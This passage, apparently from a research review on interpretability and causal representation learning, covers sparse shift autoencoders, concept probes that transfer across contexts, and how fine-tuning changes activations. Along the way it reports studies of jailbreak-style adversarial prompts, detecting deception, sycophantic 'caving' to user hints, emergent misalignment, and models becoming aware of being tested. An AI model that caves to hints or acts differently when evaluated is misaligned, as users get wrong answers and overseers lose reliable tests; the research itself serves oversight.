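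Joshi and colleagues prove two results about this procedure. The first is that, without the sparsity constraint, it recovers the concept changes up to an invertible linear map, which is too weak for steering. This result assumes that the encoding is linear. It also assumes that the directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there can't be more of these concepts than activation dimensions. Finally, the changes must span the whole space of varying concepts, which rules out a concept whose change is always a fixed combination of the other concepts' changes.

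With the constraint, the procedure recovers the changes up to order and scale, but it needs more assumptions:

- The limit β equals the true average number of concepts that differ within a pair.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, so that they don't fall on a few fixed values or in fixed proportions.
- For any two varying concepts, some pairs of texts change the first and leave the second alone, and some do the reverse.

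The proof shows that, under these assumptions, remixing the true changes always increases the average number of nonzero entries, unless the remixing only reorders or rescales them. The true concepts therefore give the sparsest description of the differences, so the constraint selects them.

### Concepts that always change together

Contexts are more likely to violate the last assumption than the others. Suppose a model encodes sentiment along (1, 0) and topic along (1, 1). If two texts differ by *a* in sentiment and *b* in topic, their activations differ by (*a* + *b*, *b*). The table counts the nonzero coordinates needed to describe such a difference using the true directions and two rival pairs of directions.

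| What differs between the texts | True: (1, 0) and (1, 1) | Rival: (2, 1) and (0, −1) | Rival: (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and topic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sentiment only | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Topic only | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If sentiment and topic change together in every pair, all three descriptions are equally sparse, so the constraint doesn't determine which is correct. An autoencoder might then return (2, 1), the sum of the two true directions, and steering with it would change both concepts.

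Adding pairs that differ only in sentiment rules out the description (2, 1) and (0, −1), but not (1, 0) and (0, 1). The direction for sentiment in the second description is right, but its direction for topic, (0, 1), is the true one minus the direction for sentiment. Steering with (0, 1) would change the topic and make the text more negative. Only pairs in which the topic changes and sentiment doesn't can rule out this description. Other concepts may change too, so pairs that differ in topic and formality would also work.

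The assumption can hold even if all but one of the varying concepts change in every pair, as long as the unchanged concept is not always the same. It also allows concepts to be correlated.

Suppose a researcher forms pairs by running each request under the same two system prompts. If one prompt makes the model both more formal and more cautious than the other, every pair differs in both respects, as in the first row of the table. More requests wouldn't help distinguish the two concepts, so the researcher would need additional system prompts that change formality and caution separately. A prompt that moved a concept by the same amount in every conversation would also break the assumption of continuous changes.

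Joshi and colleagues suggest forming pairs from any two texts in a dataset. That provides variety, but two unrelated texts differ in almost everything, so nearly every concept the model encodes would count as varying. There might then be more varying concepts than dimensions, in which case their directions could not be linearly independent.

### What sparse shift autoencoders recovered

The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers compared sparse shift autoencoders with several ordinary sparse autoencoders, including a publicly available set trained on far more data, and with linear probes trained on concept labels. For each labelled concept, they found the learned coordinate that correlated best with it, then averaged these correlations to get a score, where 1 is a perfect match.

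| Pairs of texts | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two concepts, up to two changing per pair | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changing per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
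| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The advantage is clearest for correlated concepts, where the theory predicts one. On the real datasets it is small, and for refusal it is well within the uncertainty of about 0.04. The probes did much better on sycophancy and refusal, so labels are still worth using when they are available.

Steering gave similar results. The researchers used words about occupations to learn directions for changing English to French, then applied them to words for household objects. The direction from the sparse shift autoencoder transferred well, while those from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. In another test, the researchers took the sparse shift autoencoder's direction that best matched gender and added it to the model's last layer while the model continued prompts about male-dominated professions. The text switched to female pronouns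 at a lower steering strength than with the public sparse autoencoder.

These experiments departed from the theory in two ways. Changes such as English to French look more like switches than continuous quantities, and the second result strictly excludes switches. The theory also assumes one coordinate for each varying concept, but nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text, so the researchers used as many coordinates as the activations have dimensions. When they varied the number of coordinates, extra ones made the match with the true concepts substantially worse but steering more accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better identification leads to better steering, although the two generally did improve together across datasets.

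### Datasets filtered by concept

Some deployment contexts work like filters. A tutoring service for children, for example, receives mostly simple questions. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) shows what we can learn from filtered datasets without assuming that the encoding is linear.

They begin with a base dataset whose latent variables z can have any distribution p(z). A concept is a vector a, and a·z measures how strongly a text shows the concept. Suppose we keep mostly texts in which this value is close to b, with a Gaussian tolerance of variance σ². The filtered dataset has the distribution

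p_b(z) ∝ p(z) exp(−(a·z − b)² / 2σ²),

and its log-density ratio to the base dataset is

−(a·z)² / 2σ² + b(a·z) / σ² + constant.

Because the base distribution cancels out, the ratio depends only on the concept we filtered by, even if that concept is correlated with others in the base data. Exponential tilts also give ratios that depend on weighted sums of the factors, but they leave the sums mixed together. The squared term provides the information needed to separate them.

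Rajendran and colleagues prove that we can identify n concepts, up to order, scale and a shift, from the base dataset and n + 1 suitably varied filtered datasets. The number of datasets needed depends only on how many concepts we want. If a model had 1,000 latent dimensions and we wanted five concepts, about seven datasets could be enough, whereas most theorems in causal representation learning would require about a thousand.

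For sentiment and formality, the four datasets might be ordinary texts, texts filtered by sentiment, texts filtered by formality, and texts filtered by both. The combined filter must select levels of sentiment and formality that differ from those the single filters select. More generally, for any two concepts, some dataset must be filtered by the first and not by the second. Sparse shift autoencoders require the same of pairs of texts, so the requirement doesn't seem peculiar to either method. We don't need to know which concepts each filter used.

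The researchers tested the theorem on generated data with two to four concepts and up to eight latent dimensions. They trained a network to distinguish each filtered dataset from the base, using a final layer with the form of the ratio above. The learned values closely matched the true ones, with R² between 0.94 and 0.99 after a linear fit and correlations for individual concepts between 0.86 and 0.98. They also steered a language model, LLaMA-7B, towards truthful answers, but this experiment assumed a linear direction for truth and used labelled answers, so it didn't test the theorem.

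Real contexts probably fit this description only loosely. The tutoring service filters by age, topic and length at once. The theorem allows a filter to use several concepts, but only if other contexts combine them differently. A system prompt fits even less well, because it adds text to every input instead of selecting among inputs. It would count as a filter only if the activations it produced were distributed like a selection from the ordinary ones.

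### Texts grouped by the model's behaviour

Researchers can also group texts by what the model does with them. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads short biographies and predicts whether each person earns a six-figure salary. Suppose it usually predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters, and predicts yes more often for male accountants than for female accountants. Its behaviour then falls into four classes, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

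A concept is a causal differentiating concept for two classes if it must change for a text to move from one class to the other, and if changing it alone is enough for at least some texts. Gender is such a concept for the two classes of accountants. Goyal and colleagues assume that every concept is a causal differentiating concept for some pair of classes. They also assume that the probability of class k is proportional to exp(w_k·z), where z contains the concept values and w_k contains the weights for that class.

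Their method compresses the activations into a few coordinates ẑ that predict the class. They prove that this step alone recovers the concepts up to a linear map and a shift. For each pair of classes k and l, the method then also learns a vector δ_kl with a single nonzero entry and minimises

min ‖ẑ_l − ẑ_k − δ_kl‖²,

where the minimum is over sampled texts from the two classes. In other words, the data must include a text from each class such that the two differ in only one coordinate. Together, the vectors δ_kl must cover all the coordinates. With this addition the method recovers the concepts up to order and scale. It needs no concept labels and no pairs chosen in advance, although it does need the classes of behaviour.

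In one test, the researchers used real biographies and simulated behaviour so that they knew the right answer. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the learned coordinates had an average correlation of 0.81 with occupation and gender. The correlation was 0.54 without the requirement that only one coordinate change, and 0.51 for the two most predictive features of a sparse autoencoder.

They then studied the same model's refusals, using prompts that were harmful, harmless, or harmless but harmful-sounding. The groups of prompts differed along the two learned coordinates, which the researchers interpreted as harmfulness and topic. But the training objective rewards that arrangement, and the researchers had no true values to compare it with. This result therefore shows that the model's activations can be described this way, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses these two concepts to decide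 whether to refuse.

### Two reasons a direction fails to transfer

With concept labels, researchers can check directly whether a direction found in one context works in another. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* identifies two possible reasons why a direction fails to transfer.

The probe may have learned a correlate, something that merely accompanied the concept in the training data, like the grass in photos of cows. Invariant risk minimization and similar methods can help if the correlate's relationship to the label changes across contexts.

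The model may instead encode the concept differently in the two contexts, as in the encoding h = (s, f, 2sf). The link between sentiment and the 2sf term is also unstable, since it is positive in formal texts and negative in informal ones. An invariance penalty therefore removes that term too, even though it carries the strongest signal of sentiment. If s is either 1 or −1, and each component of h has independent noise of variance 1, the remaining direction, (1, 0, 0), classifies 84% of texts correctly. Using the right direction for each context would classify 99% correctly. If the model encoded only f and 2sf, no single direction would work in both contexts, although each context's own direction would still be about 98% accurate.

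Context-Aided Representation Extraction, or CARE, tries to deal with both problems. For each labelled example it uses the activation vector h, the concept label y and the context z. It learns one direction w₀ that all contexts share, and another direction for each context. From each context's direction it removes any part parallel to w₀, which leaves a residual w_z⊥ that is orthogonal to the shared direction. It scales all these vectors to length 1 and predicts the label from

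c = w₀·h + w_z⊥·h + b.

In the example, the shared direction would be (1, 0, 0), and the residuals would be (0, 0, 1) for formal texts and (0, 0, −1) for informal ones.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses. The joint loss measures how well the combined score c predicts the label within each context. The environment signal loss measures how well the residual alone predicts it, and keeps the residuals from becoming uninformative. Training can also include one of three penalties on the shared direction: the variance of its loss across contexts, the gap between its worst and average loss, or the penalty from invariant risk minimization. After training, researchers can use the shared direction alone, which doesn't require knowing the context, or add the residual for a known context.

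The researchers prove that, for suitable weights on the two losses, CARE recovers the true directions in a simple setting. The activations are y(v + γv_j) plus Gaussian noise, where the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, v is the shared direction, v_j is the residual for context j, and all the residuals are orthogonal to v. The residual signal must be stronger than the shared one (γ > 1), and some weighted sum of the residuals, with weights adding to 1, must be zero. With only two contexts, the last condition means the residuals must point in exactly opposite directions. This is true of the example, but there is no obvious reason to expect it of, say, ordinary and adversarial prompts.

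### What happened when the context misled the probe

The experiments covered three tasks:

- **Subject–verb agreement.** The label is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and the contexts are simple sentences and sentences with a relative clause.
- **Refusal of harmful prompts.** The label is whether a request is harmful, and the contexts are direct requests and adversarial ones, which disguise the request with role-play, hypotheticals or obfuscation.
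- **Toxicity.** The label is whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic, and the contexts are eight target groups.

For the two tasks with two contexts, the researchers made the context a strong clue to the label. In the refusal task, 95% of the harmful training prompts were adversarial and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. About 25 of the 500 training prompts broke this pattern, a share the researchers write as ρ = 0.05. They then tested the directions with the pattern reversed (ρ = 0.95), so that most harmful prompts were direct. A probe that detected only the context would score about 95% before the reversal and about 5% after it.

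The table gives accuracy after the reversal, in per cent. Layer numbers are in brackets.

| Task and model | Logistic regression | Invariant risk minimization | CARE, shared direction | CARE, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, GPT-2 (10) | 19.2 | 20.6 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| Agreement, Gemma-2B (10) | 9.2 | 8.9 | 68.5 | 12.8 |
| Agreement, Ministral-3B (10) | 7.2 | 9.2 | 79.4 | 6.1 |
| Refusal, Gemma-2B (10) | 46.5 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 43.4 |
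| Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B (10) | 33.6 | 29.5 | 44.5 | 42.0 |
| Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B (15) | 37.2 | 30.7 | 51.5 | 47.3 |

All the methods scored well before the reversal. On Gemma-2B refusal, logistic regression scored 94.5%, invariant risk minimization 94.3% and CARE's shared direction 91.0%. After the reversal, the shared direction was far more accurate than the other methods. It was also the best method on Qwen2.5-7B, but its accuracy of 44.5% at layer 10 was worse than guessing, so CARE reduced the reliance on context there without removing it.

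Invariant risk minimization did about as well as logistic regression or worse, perhaps because the correlate in this test was the context itself. A probe that only detects the context is right for 95% of the examples in each of the two contexts. Its error is the same in both, so an invariance penalty does not discourage it.

A similar problem probably affected CARE's residuals. Each residual is fitted to a single context, where 95% of the examples have the same label, so it can reduce the loss by pushing every example towards that label. After the reversal, that label is wrong for most examples. This would explain why the combined score on Ministral-3B was only 6.1%, when the shared direction alone reached 79.4%.

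CARE also transferred to new data. The researchers tested it on a sample from WildGuard, a separate set of safe and unsafe prompts, with equal numbers of direct and adversarial prompts. On Gemma-2B the shared direction classified 79.7% of them correctly, compared with 66.5% for the best other method. On Qwen2.5-7B the lead was only about three percentage points. In the toxicity task, the researchers tested the directions on statements about five groups that were absent from the training data. The shared direction was the most accurate in 11 of 15 comparisons (five groups, each tested with three combinations of model and layer).

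Steering gave a different ranking. The researchers changed the activations along each direction and computed how likely the model's original response was relative to the opposite one, so a lower ratio means better steering. On Gemma-2B refusal after the reversal, the ratio was 0.81 for logistic regression, 0.010 for CARE's shared direction and 0.006 with the residual added. The difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts also steered well, with a ratio of 0.044, although it was only 44% accurate as a probe. A refusal direction that other researchers had chosen for its effect on behaviour achieved 0.009 but classified prompts no better than chance. Perhaps the model represents whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it along different directions, so the best direction for detecting harmful requests isn't the best for controlling refusal.

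### Did the contexts do the work?

A further test makes it less clear that CARE's results show contexts can serve as environments. The researchers repeated the subject–verb task after randomly flipping some of the context labels. With half of them flipped, the labels were no better than chance, but the shared direction still scored 75.0% on the reversed data for Ministral-3B, compared with 77.6% with correct labels. For GPT-2, it scored 88.0%, higher than the 83.5% with correct labels.

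Most of CARE's advantage over logistic regression on this task therefore can't have come from knowing the contexts. One possible explanation is that the residuals absorb the context's clue whichever examples they are assigned to, and the shared direction, which has to be orthogonal to them, captures whatever else predicts the label. The context labels did matter for the residuals. On Ministral-3B, the average cosine similarity between residuals learned from random context labels and those learned from correct ones was only 0.24, compared with 0.87 for the shared direction. This test covered one task and two models, and the context labels may matter more elsewhere.

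The three optional penalties also had mixed effects. On validation data from the training distribution, averaged over ten combinations of task, model and layer, the shared direction was 84.5% accurate without a penalty. Penalising the gap between the worst and average loss raised accuracy to about 89%, and penalising the variance of the losses raised it to about 88%. The penalty from invariant risk minimization lowered it to about 71%.

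### The swap-cost test

To find out whether the residuals carry information about a concept, the researchers exchange them. They classify each example with the residual for its own context, classify it again with the residual for another context, and subtract:

swap cost = accuracy with the right residual − accuracy with the wrong one.

If a single shared direction performs almost as well as separate directions fitted to each context, it captures most of what the model encodes about the concept. If it performs much worse, the model encodes part of the concept differently in each context.

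The researchers tested this on data where they had set the answer themselves. They used GPT-2 activations as background noise and added signals for a concept in two contexts. They made the context a strong predictor of the label in training and reversed that relationship for testing. The swap cost was close to zero when only a shared direction carried the concept. It was positive but modest when each context also had its own signals, and large when those signals partly opposed the shared direction. It was also large when the two contexts had conflicting directions and no useful shared one.

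When the concept had a single shared direction, nearly every method worked. Logistic regression reached 99.7% accuracy, invariant risk minimization 99.3% and a penalty on the variance of the losses 99.9%. When the contexts had conflicting directions, the same three methods reached 54.1%, 36.3% and 57.7%, while CARE reached 96.4% with its residuals and the variance penalty. A plain invariance penalty can therefore help when a probe has learned a correlate, but it can't find a single direction that works in every context if none exists.

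A negative swap cost would also be informative. If a residual captures only which label usually accompanies its context, it will mislead the classifier on reversed data, and swapping it for another would probably improve accuracy. We might expect this for Ministral-3B on subject–verb agreement. Running the test on real refusal prompts could help show whether a model encodes harmfulness differently in adversarial requests or the residuals merely reflect that most adversarial requests in the training data were harmful.

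## Does fine-tuning change the factors or the way they are encoded?

Fine-tuning, unlike a new prompt, changes a model's weights, so the resulting shift in activations is harder to interpret. Suppose we fine-tune a model on customer complaints and its activations shift. Anger may now be active more often, the model may encode anger along a different direction, or both. The methods that separate factors by comparing environments allow the factors to change but not the way they are encoded, and *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) states this as its main assumption.

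### When a direction moves

In the earlier example, a model encodes sentiment along (1, 0) and formality along (1, 1), both with variance 1, so its activations have covariance matrix S₀ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. When only the variance of sentiment changed, the eigenvectors of S₁S₀⁻¹ recovered both directions.

Now suppose that a fine-tuning run raises the variance of sentiment to 4 and also moves the direction for formality from (1, 1) to (0, 1). A text's activations are then (s, f) instead of (s + f, f), so

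S₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 1]] and S₁S₀⁻¹ = [[4, −4], [−1, 2]].

The eigenvectors are now roughly (1, −0.31) and (1, 0.81). Neither matches a true direction from before or after the run, even though the direction for sentiment did not change. The eigenvalues, about 5.2 and 0.76, are also wrong, since the variances changed by factors of 4 and 1.

The mistake can't be detected from the result, because a model that had always encoded two factors along (1, −0.31) and (1, 0.81), with their variances changing by those ratios, would produce exactly the same pair of covariance matrices. If the run had moved the direction for formality and left both variances at 1, the calculation would still have returned two factors that don't exist, with variances multiplied by about 2.6 and 0.38.

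The nonlinear theorems have the same weakness. They rely on the encoding's effect on volume cancelling out when we compare environments. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* that this effect no longer cancels if the encoding varies. They repair the proof by requiring the encoding to preserve volume, which they acknowledge is strict. This requirement wouldn't fix the calculation above, because both encodings in the example already preserve volume.

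### Reading every model's texts with one model

One way to restore a shared encoding is to have a single fixed model, the reader, process every model's answers to the same prompts, instead of using the fine-tuned models' own activations. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with a sparse autoencoder of 65,536 features. They recorded which features were active in each text and compared how often each feature appeared in different models' texts.

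They applied this method to LLaVA-Next, whose language component is a fine-tuned version of Vicuna-7B. Its answers were sarcastic 5 percentage points more often than Vicuna's and contained stray words such as "nobody" 8.6 points more often. The method also works for changes of context. Gemini 2.5 Flash used structured thinking in its answers to coding problems 19 points more often when its system prompt included a statement that it was being evaluated.

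The reader needs to see the prompts as well as the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that the meaning of "yes, you should do it" depends on whether the user asked about helping a friend or hurting one.

This design assumes that whatever fine-tuning changed is visible in the text. That is a serious limitation for studying deception, because a lie and an honest mistake can be worded identically. The design also finds the reader model's factors, which may differ from those of the model that wrote the text. The choice of reader also matters for safety. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the autoencoder's features, perhaps because the company that released it had removed many of the harmful ones.

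### Running the same texts through both models

We can also run identical texts through the original model and the fine-tuned one, and treat the two activation vectors for each text as two views of it. Crosscoders use data of this kind. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, compare such views to an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test, which each depend on part of a patient's health in their own way. Every view has its own encoding, so nothing requires the models to share one. The method trains a separate encoder g_k for each view k, and minimises

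Σ E‖g_k(x_k) − g_l(x_l)‖ − Σ H(g_k(x_k)),

where the first sum runs over pairs of views. That sum makes the encoders agree on each text, and the entropy H keeps them from agreeing by always returning the same value. The researchers prove that this procedure recovers the factors that all the views share, as a block.

In the example, the two views of a text are (s + f, f) and (s, f). They share both factors, so the block contains both, still mixed together. We can use the pairs to learn how to translate one model's activations into the other's, but not which directions represent sentiment and formality. Pairing also removes the variation we wanted to use, because both models get the same texts, so sentiment can't vary more for one model than for the other.

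An intent to deceive is a property of the model rather than the text, so fine-tuning may change it even when the input stays the same. If it does, the views no longer share that intent, and this design could fail to recover it. The same applies to any changed factor that depends on the unchanged ones.

With more checkpoints, we may be able to separate the factors inside the block. Richard, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Independent Component Analysis for Multi-Subject Neuroimaging*, study brain recordings of people who receive the same stimulus. They model person i's recording as

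x_i = A_i(s + n_i),

where s contains independent components that everyone shares, n_i is that person's deviation from them, and A_i is that person's own encoding. With at least three people, they can identify the components up to order and sign if the components are non-Gaussian. Gaussian components are identifiable too, provided that the variances of their deviations follow different patterns across people.

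Suppose we replace the people with three checkpoints. The deviations might have variances of 0.1, 1 and 1 for sentiment, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 for formality. These patterns differ, so the activations would determine both directions in every checkpoint, even if each checkpoint had its own encoding. But the statistical model is linear and treats everything that differs between checkpoints as random noise independent of the shared components. A run that made a language model more agreeable only when the user was wrong would break that assumption. Richard and colleagues also warn that a standard way to estimate the directions can fail badly after a small sampling error, and propose a more robust method.

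### Aligning the two activation spaces

A third design fits a map from one activation space to the other, applies it, and then compares the models as if they had always shared an encoding. The usual choice is a rotation. If the rows of A and B are the two models' activations for the same texts, orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the matrix R that

minimises ‖AR − B‖, subject to RᵀR = I.

*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) uses maps like this to translate a model's activations into a reference space of labelled sparse autoencoder features, so there is no need to train and label a new autoencoder for each model.

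A rotation preserves angles, so it can correct for a run that turned the whole space but not for one that changed the angle between two concepts. In the example, the angle between sentiment and formality grows from 45° to 90°. If both factors have variance 1 in the texts used for fitting, the best rotation turns the old directions by about 27°. This brings the formality direction to about 18° from its new position, but moves the sentiment direction, which was already correct, about 27° off.

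An unrestricted linear map would align the two encodings perfectly, but it could also erase the change we want to detect. If a fine-tuning run doubled the model's response to sentiment, so that the activations became (2s, f), the map would halve that coordinate and no difference would remain.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found a similar trade-off between models that had each learned a different language. A rotation matched sentences to their translations 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without alignment. A more flexible map reduced the average squared error from 0.689 to 0.439, but distorted the angles and matched fewer sentences correctly.

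It may help to fit the map on texts that the fine-tuning shouldn't have affected, and then compare the models on other texts. *Double Trouble* (2026) does something similar with language models trained on different languages, fitting a rotation on one set of English words and measuring disagreement on held-out concepts. But the texts used for fitting have to cover the space. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) fitted rotations in at least 3,072 dimensions using 750 claims, which left the rotation undetermined in most directions. This did little harm there, because those directions carried at most 1.7% of a new activation. But a rarely active factor such as deception could easily lie in those directions.

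### The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis

This would be easier if fine-tuning changed only a few things at a time. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2021) proposes the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small natural changes in a distribution usually affect only some of the causal mechanisms behind it.

They illustrate the idea with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, so we can write the joint distribution as P(altitude) · P(temperature | altitude). The two countries have stations at different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in roughly the same way in both, so only the first term changes. If we write the same distribution the other way round, as P(temperature) · P(altitude | temperature), both terms change.

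Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, use this to find causal structure. They assume that each environment changes at least one mechanism but not all of them. For every candidate causal graph, they count how many of its terms change between each pair of environments, and prove that no graph has a lower count than the true one. With enough environments that each change few mechanisms, the true graph is very likely to be the only one with the lowest count. The environments have to be compared in pairs because, if one changes sentiment and another changes formality, pooling them makes it look as though everything changed.

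Perry and colleagues assume that we observe the variables, but similar reasoning can help us choose coordinates. When only the variance of sentiment rose to 4, one number changed in the true coordinates. In the rival coordinates (2, 1) and (0, 1), both variances rose from 0.5 to 1.25 and the covariance fell from 0 to −0.75. Preferring coordinates in which few numbers change would therefore favour the true ones.

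There are reasons to doubt that the hypothesis holds for fine-tuning. If it did, a run on maths problems might change how readily a model writes out its working and leave most other mechanisms alone. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) notes that only parts of a model need adapting if it follows the causal factorisation, and that otherwise the whole model needs fine-tuning. Nobody builds language models to follow that factorisation, and fine-tuning can adjust every weight at once. Narrow training data can also cause broad changes, as emergent misalignment shows. Even if a run changed only one mechanism, the encoding could change too, because the hypothesis is about the mechanisms that set the factors, not how the model encodes them.

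### How far does fine-tuning move the activations?

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small, already instruction-tuned Google model. Each copy learned one task: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school maths (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) or calling software tools. The first three tasks used 2,000 examples each and the last used only 50. Chopra ran the same texts through the original model and each fine-tuned copy, and passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. The table compares before and after training by cosine similarity, where 1 means no change in direction.

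| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The activations differ somewhat more than they appear to from their cosine of 0.96. That cosine is an angle of 16°, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 28% of their length. The features at layer 22 differ considerably, but they exaggerate some changes because this autoencoder sets any feature below a threshold to zero, so a small change in the activations can switch a feature off completely.

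Fine-tuning changed early layers in a simpler way than late ones. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 79% of the variance in the change for MultiNLI, GSM8K and tool calling, compared with 17% to 33% for the leading direction at layer 22. A single direction may blend several concepts, though, so a change along it isn't necessarily a change in one concept.

Chopra also found that fine-tuning disturbed features unrelated to the task. Features about computer code were the largest group among those that switched on or off at layer 22 for both GSM8K and MultiNLI, though neither task involves code. But the groups were small, with about five of 20 features for GSM8K and four of ten for MultiNLI. The evidence that safety training acts mainly on early layers is also weak. It is the difference between 30 features at layer 7 and ten at layer 22, but the analysis selects ten features for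 each unusual direction, so the difference is only between three directions and one.

A moved encoding could produce some of these unrelated changes. In the two-factor example, a dictionary fitted to the original model would compute sentiment as h₁ − h₂ and formality as h₂. After the direction for formality moves to (0, 1), the activations are (s, f), so the dictionary would compute sentiment as s − f instead of s. Sentiment would appear to have changed on almost every text, although the run moved only the direction for formality.

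It would also help to know how much the features change after training on any data. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* calls for placebo controls to separate the effect of a particular intervention from generic drift. One such control might be a run of the same length on neutral text, which Chopra's study lacks.

### Do the changes look sparse?

The best evidence for sparse changes comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 maths problems with worked solutions and measured the change in its sparse autoencoder features at layer 25. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change, while the change in the raw activations was spread more evenly across dimensions.

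The change is fairly concentrated, with a quarter of it in 100 features, but the other three-quarters lies elsewhere. Removing the most-changed features quickly reduced the model's accuracy on maths, while removing random ones did little. But most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given text, so a fairer control would have been to remove features as active as the most-changed ones.

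The researchers also put the worked solutions in the original model's prompt instead of training on them, and 57 of the 100 most-changed features were the same as after fine-tuning. A prompt can't change the encoding, so fine-tuning may have changed many of these features by making existing factors more or less active.

The changes in the weights don't look sparse. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) compared base models with versions that had been instruction-tuned or trained on long written reasoning. It decomposed each weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V and U are input and output directions and the singular values in Σ give how strongly each pair is linked. Both kinds of training multiplied nearly all the singular values by about the same factor across layers and applied almost the same rotation to the input and output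 directions.

This doesn't mean the models' factors changed everywhere. If several singular values are equal, rotating their input and output directions together leaves W unchanged, so a large rotation can accompany a small change in what the matrix does. Changing a few factors could also change many weights.

### Do the base model's features survive?

An autoencoder trained on a base model offers a partial test of whether fine-tuning changed the encoding. If it still reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations well, its directions probably still fit, even if different features are now active. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applied this test to Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, an autoencoder from the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned model as one trained on that model. At layer 27, the deepest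 tested, the two differed clearly. Chopra didn't report reconstruction error, so this test can't be used to distinguish changed activity from changed directions in that study.

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, compare models without needing shared coordinates. They group each model's activations into clusters and measure whether the two models' clusters group the same tokens together. The score is 1 minus the average of |a_ij − b_ij|, where a_ij and b_ij measure how similarly the first and second models, respectively, cluster tokens i and j. Rotating the whole activation space would therefore change the score little.

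They applied the score to Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage of training. The largest shift came between the base model and the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint. The later stages, preference training and then reinforcement learning, left the early layers largely unchanged, and reinforcement learning also preserved most of the late-layer clusters. These measurements used sentences from Wikipedia, where a factor such as deception would seldom be active. The clusters also left out more than half the tokens in a typical layer.

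Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed "caving" through these stages. A model caves when it gives up a correct multiple-choice answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example when the user suggests it. They traced caving to a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to the values they have without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%.

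The base models already have these heads. Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the fine-tuned model barely changed how often it caved. But fine-tuning the base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained hints, made it cave in chat format at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Adding a single direction to the base model's activations had a similar effect, though the altered model also answered only 40% of questions correctly without a hint, compared with 79%.

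Reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, the researchers swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the checkpoints before and after this stage. The swap moved each checkpoint's response 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. So these stages seem to have changed when and how strongly the model uses an existing mechanism, which is closer to changing a factor than to changing its encoding. This result is for multiple-choice questions, and the same heads contribute only modestly to sycophancy in free-form answers.

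Checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning seem safer to compare than the base model and its first fine-tuned version, at least outside the deepest layers. But a training stage that doesn't change the encoding may also change too few factors to tell them apart.

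## What does comparing a model before and after fine-tuning reveal?

Researchers already compare models before and after fine-tuning, a practice called model diffing. The name comes from software, where a "diff" shows which lines changed between two versions of a program. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) argue that such comparisons can reveal behaviours nobody thought to test for. They mention that Anthropic used model diffing to track how awareness of being tested emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

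Model diffing is the existing practice closest to the proposal, because it studies what fine-tuning changes and needs no concept labels. But it usually compares only two models, and most methods rely on sparsity to split the difference between them into separate features.

### How a crosscoder works

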